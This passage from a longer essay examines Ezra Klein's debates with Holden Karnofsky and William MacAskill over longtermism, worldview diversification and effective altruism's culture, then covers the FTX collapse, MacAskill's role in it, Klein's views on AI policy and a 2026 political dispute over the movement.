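His point about growth answers the child-allowance example only if the allowance works through growth. The allowance might also produce better-educated citizens who handle dangerous technology more wisely, which could have a lasting effect.

MacAskill gave Publishers Weekly three rules for dealing with the remaining uncertainty, using the analogy of an expedition into uncharted terrain. The explorers should take things that are useful almost anywhere, such as matches and first-aid supplies, choose routes that leave other routes open, and climb a hill for a better view. These rules are reasonable, but they would suit any cautious government and don't settle whether the $5 billion should go to the children.

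Klein had more trouble with Karnofsky's claim that this could be the most important century in history. Karnofsky argued that for long periods, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. AI that could do research would restore the loop, because extra resources can pay for extra computers, and growth might become explosive. He thought such AI was more likely than not this century, though the systems of 2021 weren't inventing anything on their own.

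Klein pressed Karnofsky on physical limits, such as new drugs needing human trials and houses needing wood. Karnofsky conceded that trials might still take years, but expected AI to come up with a very large number of candidate drugs at once. Klein wasn't convinced, saying in his introduction that he had "a lot of trouble believing" the wilder predictions, though he thought it was good to entertain them.

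MacAskill admitted in the Times essay that all this might seem "too wild to be true", and attributed this to the unusual time we live in. The world economy doubles about every 19 years, but it barely grew for most of human history. If growth continued at today's rate for 10,000 years, every atom within reach would have to produce a trillion civilisations' worth of output. So rapid growth must be brief. But it could end in stagnation, which Karnofsky considered a serious possibility, and the calculation doesn't show that transformative AI is coming.

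Klein also asked why anyone should build a digital mind if the predictions were right. Rich countries could have vaccinated poorer ones for a few billion dollars, but he expected that they wouldn't. He thought people who find it hard to see a cow as kin would find it even harder to see a digital mind that way. He suggested that perhaps humanity should "chill a little bit", share more and protect the climate. He had in mind the novelist Richard Powers, who wants a closer relationship with nature. The New York Times lists Klein's conversation with Powers in the MacAskill episode's notes.

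Karnofsky said he would go slowly if it were up to him, but he thought the economic incentives were too strong for the whole world to stop, and he didn't want to give up growth while so many people were poor. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he thought a related argument was wrong, namely that if technology is advancing faster than our wisdom, slower growth would give moral and political thinking time to catch up. He counted faster progress as a benefit, partly because it makes a very long stagnation less likely. Klein's disagreement here is about policy, and it gets stronger the more seriously one takes the forecasts.

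### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky answered the moral blackmail with worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of committing them all to one. Klein said he really liked the idea. Open Philanthropy adopted it because a small change in its moral assumptions could otherwise move its whole budget from one cause to another.

Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against cages free several chickens for every dollar. If "several" means three, the $4,000 or so that saves one person from malaria would free 12,000 chickens. Suppose helping a chicken is worth 1% as much as helping a person, a figure Klein disliked even though he is a vegan. Spending the money on chickens would then do 120 times as much good, and a consistent donor would give them everything. If helping a chicken is worth only a millionth as much, spending the money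 on people would do about 83 times as much good, and the chickens would get nothing. Karnofsky acknowledged that freeing a chicken isn't really comparable to saving a life, but more careful figures could produce the same all-or-nothing result. Counting every future generation could make both causes negligible by comparison.

Open Philanthropy instead splits its money into separate buckets, each with its own outlook. Farm animal welfare gets so little funding that Karnofsky thought a tenth of a large budget could transform the field. The argument against splitting the money is that a donor who won't commit to a consistent exchange rate between causes may just be spreading money around to feel good. The method also doesn't determine how large each bucket should be. In 2018 Open Philanthropy said it would probably recommend at least half of its available capital for longtermist work, though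 Klein noted that this figure could change.

Klein called each episode of his show a little exercise in worldview diversification, and was struck by how many people want their own ideology to dominate even when they aren't fully confident in it. His later question to MacAskill, about which "moral weirdos" deserve more attention, fits that outlook, though this connection is also an inference.

MacAskill wasn't asking for the whole budget either, but his reason was different. He told 80,000 Hours that the best targeted opportunities would eventually run out, and helping the future would then simply mean building a flourishing society. Karnofsky would hold money back even while good opportunities remained, in case the outlook itself was wrong. MacAskill's preference for actions that look good from many points of view, which he called "robust effective altruism", was closer to Karnofsky's reasoning.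 But it leads to projects a longtermist and a sceptic could both support, such as clean energy, whereas Open Philanthropy is willing to fund things that one of them would consider a waste.

### Coldness and false precision

Klein compared the culture of effective altruism to "a philosophy grad seminar that never ends", which he considered both its best and its worst quality. He thought it could be "performatively cold or logical", with a narrow view of human flourishing. He recalled MacAskill's thought experiment about a burning building with a family in one room and expensive art in another. As Klein remembered it, you were obviously supposed to save the family, and then ask why people donate to museums instead of buying bed nets. He suspected that many effective altruists would now rescue the art, sell it for $500,000 and buy the nets, which would save between 100 and 167 people by GiveWell's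 estimates of what it costs to save a life.

Klein called this "pretty dangerous territory". Karnofsky agreed that you shouldn't run in and save the painting. He thought nobody should be the kind of person who keeps letting down those around them because of some strange calculation, and that it was fine simply to draw a line.

Klein had made a related complaint to Wiblin, that people can mistake an aesthetic of rationality for rationality itself. If they expect everyone to argue like a computer, they won't listen to somebody who is shouting or crying, and they may miss something important. This is a criticism of a community, so longtermism could be true even if all its supporters were like that. But they would find it hard to notice the anger Klein had warned them about.

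MacAskill sounded much warmer in August 2022. He began the Times essay by asking readers to imagine living every human life in turn, and described morality as putting ourselves in other people's shoes. He told 80,000 Hours that whatever you care about, whether joy, adventure, achievement or the natural environment, almost all of it lies in the future. This is a broad view of what makes life good, but the argument still depends on quantity.

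Klein's complaint about false precision is more about the reasoning itself. He told Wiblin that he really liked Ord but was uneasy about the table in *The Precipice* that gives odds for catastrophes on which Ord has no actual data. Readers find "1 in 30" more convincing than "a low but real chance", even when the author knows no more in either case. In the Times essay, MacAskill repeated Ord's overall figure, a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, and compared it to Russian roulette without mentioning how rough it was. Longtermists do need numbers of some kind, however, because risks of 1 in 30 and 1 in 3,000 could both be called low but real, yet they would justify very different budgets.

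## What changed after FTX collapsed?

Three months after the episode, the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a large share of the money for longtermist projects was lost. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded both FTX and a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research. In November 2022, after someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. An exchange, unlike a bank, isn't supposed to lend out its customers' money, so it should be able to repay them all at once. FTX couldn't repay them because Alameda had been using the deposits.

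MacAskill discussed these events in a 2024 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* He said that more than a million people couldn't get their money out, and that for some it was most of their savings. Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues pleaded guilty to fraud. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in late 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

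### MacAskill's part in it

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an MIT student, in 2012. They had lunch before MacAskill's talk on careers and discussed earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, write that MacAskill pitched the strategy to him. MacAskill remembers that Bankman-Fried already took part in online discussions of the idea and was also considering politics and journalism. He doesn't dispute that Bankman-Fried came into the movement through him. He later called this "a matter of great shame" in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk (*William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*).

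MacAskill and Bankman-Fried were out of touch in 2020, but MacAskill contacted him again in early 2021 to find out whether Bankman-Fried, now a billionaire, still meant to give his money away. In January 2022 MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser to the FTX Future Fund, which launched the next month. He advised on hiring and on how much to spend on AI, pandemics and nuclear war. He also wanted a name that would put some distance between the fund and a crypto company, but people kept calling it the FTX Future Fund.

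MacAskill was also on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. Mounk writes in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that the fund gave $30 million to a British charity on whose board MacAskill sat. MacAskill has since written that his roles as board member, adviser and best-known advocate "interfered with each other" once FTX collapsed. But the conflict of interest existed before the collapse, because he was advising a donor while helping to govern an organisation that wanted donations.

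Reports differ on how much the fund gave away. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* gives a figure of more than $190 million since the launch, but doesn't specify whether this includes grants promised but not yet paid. The press also reported a figure of over $130 million for 2022, which may come from an earlier count or leave out unpaid grants. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) reports that FTX sources had earmarked $16.5 billion for effective altruist causes, far more than either amount.

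Still, observers had expected the fund to provide up to 40% of the movement's longtermist grants that year, and dozens of projects had planned around its money. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments on 10 November. Global health funding was much less exposed to the collapse. GiveWell had directed $529 million to its recommended charities in 2021, mostly for work on diseases such as malaria.

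MacAskill and the fund's staff resigned because they feared that FTX "may have engaged in deception or dishonesty". In a Twitter thread that month, he wrote that if FTX had misused customers' money, those responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He added that a clear-thinking effective altruist "should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and cited passages in *What We Owe the Future* and *The Precipice* that had already made this point. He also wrote that he had been "probably wrong" to think it speculative and unlikely that people would use the movement's ideas to do harm.

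He then said little about it in public until April 2024. His own lawyers advised him to keep quiet, and so did the law firm that Effective Ventures had hired to investigate its links with FTX.

### The warnings

In early 2018 several of Alameda's managers tried to buy Bankman-Fried out and left when he refused. They told MacAskill that he was reckless and more inclined to double down than to accept a lower return, and they expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX appeared to make billions, MacAskill concluded that the managers had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) writes that several of the people who had left thought the same. Some of them traded on FTX, and one kept most of his savings there.

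Some people who replied to the post were dissatisfied. One reader noticed that MacAskill mentioned only complaints about business, whereas Time magazine had reported that people raised ethical concerns with him directly. Another quoted a document by former Alameda staff, as reported by Time: "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain."

Fraud on this scale was still hard to foresee. In March 2022 Metaculus users put the chance that FTX would default on customers' funds that year at 1.3%. In late 2021 a reader of MacAskill's post had estimated the chance at 10% a year, but was thinking of hackers and bad investments, and halved the figure the following spring. These forecasts are a fair defence against the charge that MacAskill should have known about the fraud, but a weaker defence of his decision to recommend Bankman-Fried to the public. A history of complaints about someone's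 honesty is a reason not to recommend them, even if nobody suspects a crime.

MacAskill had presented Bankman-Fried on podcasts as a model of earning to give, and had written that it was "awesome" that he was a vegan and drove a Corolla. He had also visited the luxury resort in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine other people. A colleague told MacAskill that it was nicer than they wanted but that nothing else suitable was available, which he found credible partly because their offices were so cramped. MacAskill recalls asking a successful crypto investor about Bankman-Fried and being told, "He is a god." He now thinks a "crazy halo effect" surrounded Bankman-Fried.

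### Did the movement's philosophy cause the fraud?

In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, Dylan Matthews (2022), Klein's former colleague at Vox, blamed effective altruism's culture, which he called "deeply immature and myopic", and the influence of philosophers within it. He didn't blame longtermism or earning to give. Philosophers advance their careers by following strange arguments to extreme conclusions. This is useful in a seminar, but Matthews thought it dangerous once they were helping to direct billions of dollars. He also thought it increasingly likely that Bankman-Fried had done wrong "precisely because he believed in utilitarianism and effective altruism". Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall.

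The philosopher Richard Chappell replied the same day in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* (2022). He agreed about the immaturity but not about philosophy, which doesn't tell anyone to put a philosopher-king in charge of a company. He doubted that replacing 30-year-old philosophers with equally young anti-capitalist activists would help. He thought the movement lacked both respect for established procedures and older advisers who understand why institutions have them.

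In FTX's case, there is good evidence for Chappell's diagnosis. MacAskill says the company had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress that "a very small group of grossly inexperienced and unsophisticated individuals" had controlled the company. But missing controls explain only why nobody stopped the fraud, and Matthews also made a claim about motive.

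MacAskill considered whether Bankman-Fried had committed the fraud after calculating its expected value. He had some reason to suspect this, because Bankman-Fried once said in an interview that he would bet the whole world on a gamble with slightly positive expected value, which is more or less the bet MacAskill had told Tyler Cowen he didn't want to take. MacAskill decided that Bankman-Fried probably hadn't made such a calculation. The trial didn't turn one up, and the fraud was a terrible bet by anyone's values. He also relied on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, which argues that such criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits carefully and often barely think about what they are doing.

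MacAskill's point about a terrible bet proves less than he suggests, since someone who would stake the world on a coin weighted slightly in his favour might well make terrible bets. MacAskill does allow for less direct influences. Doing good may have made Bankman-Fried feel entitled to do wrong, and his general attitude to risk may have led him to ignore the downside. These explanations seem more plausible than a deliberate utilitarian fraud, but under them the movement's ideas still played some part in what happened.

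A forum commenter used statistics to argue for a closer connection. He wrote that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population but have committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. The comparison is striking, but it is based almost entirely on FTX, and a single case isn't enough to establish a rate.

### People, institutions and longtermism

MacAskill's main conclusion is that nobody should assume a good person will behave well with a lot of power and no oversight. He told Mounk that success had corrupted Bankman-Fried, who made bets that other people thought foolish, won them, and came to see everyone else as slow. MacAskill now rejects what he calls "EA exceptionalism" and assumes that people who give generously are about as likely as anyone else to lie or commit crimes.

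Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, thought this left out too much of Bankman-Fried's character. He suggested that someone who feels little guilt or empathy might be five or ten times as likely to commit a major fraud. MacAskill said that was probably right, but that it is much easier to check whether a company has a board than whether its founder feels guilt.

He also thinks effective altruists should now follow ordinary moral rules more visibly than other people do. If everyone else drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, for example, they should drive at 30. A reader objected that the trouble had been one man driving at 60 while those who noticed failed to stop him. On that view, the movement needs people who will confront their allies more than it needs people who follow every rule carefully.

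The philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) is harsher. He writes that the philosophers captured some billionaires, who then captured the philosophers, and that the movement's founders have always struggled to escape accountability. MacAskill has given up his board seats for now, and says he should have started building a larger board at Effective Ventures as early as 2017. Both responses fit his view about oversight, though they came after the damage.

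The collapse bears more on longtermism's third premise, that we can make future people's lives better, than on the first two. Future people could still count, and there could still be a lot of them, even if a fraudster believed so too. Inside Philanthropy predicted that donors would doubt longtermists' ability to foresee the distant future when they hadn't seen through their own main funder. Professional investors didn't see through him either, which is a good excuse for MacAskill but does little to defend longtermism. If well-informed people can be this wrong about a company they deal with every week, they should be modest about what their grants will achieve in a century.

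Longtermism also worsens the "ends justify the means" problem. A person who thinks that trillions of lives depend on their donations can use the same arithmetic to excuse almost any theft. MacAskill answers that nobody should be certain of utilitarianism, and that moral uncertainty means respecting common-sense prohibitions even when breaking them seems to do more good. He admits that he used to treat this as an afterthought when he explained effective altruism, and says he now wants to include it from the start.

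### Klein on capitalism

Klein returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2023 to talk about AI policy. Neither he nor Rob Wiblin mentioned FTX, but one of Klein's criticisms is relevant to it. He said that effective altruism has a "blind spot" about capitalism, which he didn't think was an accident, and that its members aren't very interested in or comfortable with criticising business models or wealthy people.

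Wiblin answered that plenty of people in the movement were saying capitalism might destroy the world, because competition pushes AI companies to cut corners. Klein granted that they had noticed the race "all of a sudden", but thought they still neglected the more ordinary question of how companies would make money from AI. Chatbots were attracting far more investment than scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because chatbots had an obvious route to profit. He suggested that governments offer prizes of perhaps a billion dollars for AI that solves particular scientific problems, and ban companies from making money by using AI to manipulate consumers. He also feared what might happen if a trading fund used a system it didn't understand and told it to make as much money as possible.

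The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* similarly complains that the movement's intensity about saving the world is hard to reconcile with its closeness to rich people who don't pay their fair share of tax. MacAskill's recollections give this some support. He told Clearer Thinking that he was apprehensive when a crypto billionaire began speaking for effective altruism, but his worry was about the reputation of crypto and of billionaires, and it went away when the press coverage was so positive.

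### Klein on AI and Washington

Klein told Wiblin that he probably knew more people worried about AI risk than almost any other national political columnist, and that their behaviour puzzled him. Many worked at AI companies, building the technology that terrified them in a race they admitted they couldn't stop. Far fewer had moved to Washington to persuade the government to stop it. He thought the reason was less greed than that AI is fun to work on and San Francisco is full of people to have wild conversations with. But he thought people were "not that afraid" if they would devote their lives to the problem only as long as they didn't have to live in Washington.

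Wiblin explained it differently. He said most people in the field had assumed until recently that governments would take no serious interest in AI, which he now considered a "massive blunder". He added that if AI improved very quickly, only the companies might be able to react in time, so it would matter who worked there. Klein replied that he could have told them governments would get interested. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither settles how dangerous AI is, since people often fail to act on well-founded fears.

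Klein's more practical complaint was that these people didn't know who made policy. They hadn't read the speech on AI by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, or heard of Ted Lieu, a congressman working on the subject. In Klein's experience, about seven people end up mattering on any issue, and what they do depends heavily on whom they know and trust. He recalled a crypto lobbying group with perhaps a dozen staff that suddenly became important when Congress took up crypto, because it was already there. As a counterexample, he praised a Georgetown research centre with effective altruist funding, where he believed Schumer had given his speech. Wiblin later added a correction that Schumer had spoken at a different think tank with a similar name.

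Klein wanted AI development to slow down, but he thought a campaign for a pause would lose. He thought Congress could instead require companies to meet standards before they released a product. Requiring them to explain how their models reach decisions might by itself take the major systems off the market, because nobody knew how to do it. He favoured making developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen, just as a manufacturer is liable if its microwave explodes when a child presses all the buttons, but not if someone hits a person with it. He also wanted much more public money for safety research. He was less sure about independent audits, because he doubted that auditors understood the models well enough, and a meaningless audit could make a dangerous product look safe.

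All this depended on there being enough time. Klein still had "a fair amount of scepticism" that human-level AI would arrive soon, and he wasn't convinced that the next generation of language models would be a big advance. But he said he didn't trust his own views on the speed of progress. If progress turned out to be very fast, he thought policy would fall so far behind that there would be little to do but hope.

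Klein seems to have become more concerned about the pace of AI progress since then. *Now is the time of monsters*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a reader's summary of an argument he made around the start of Donald Trump's second presidency. It lists AI, with its accelerating capabilities, as one of four large forces changing the world, along with Trump's return, climate change and falling birth rates. This contrasts with his earlier doubts about the next big advance, though AI is still only one of the four. Klein has also since interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. The invitation shows that Klein takes the argument seriously, though he may not accept it.

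### The dispute of 2026

In 2026 effective altruism became a political target because of AI. The US Defense Department published a post that read "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) says the post seemed unprompted and started a "blood feud" between the movement's adherents and the Trump White House.

Gyauch-Lewis has no sympathy for either the White House or the movement. According to the article's subheading, Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves. This is a much stronger criticism than Klein's point about capitalism. Klein thought that effective altruists were too comfortable around wealth and too fond of working at AI companies.

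MacAskill's earlier remarks are a partial defence. He advises people who earn very high salaries in order to give to consider donating half or more, which is hard to reconcile with justifying hoarding. He told Mounk that AI was the world's most serious problem, partly because it could help a small group seize power. After FTX collapsed, he also rejected the idea that AI will be safe as long as "the good guys" run the companies, and called for outside oversight and better incentives.

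These remarks show that an effective altruist can oppose oligarchy, and that one of the movement's founders does. They don't rebut the charge about the movement's ties to the companies. People who join an AI company to make it safer also help it compete, and may come to depend on its success. Wiblin told Klein that somebody responsible needs to be inside if progress is very fast. That is a reason to accept the risk, but it relies on those people behaving well under pressure, which MacAskill says he learned from FTX not to assume.
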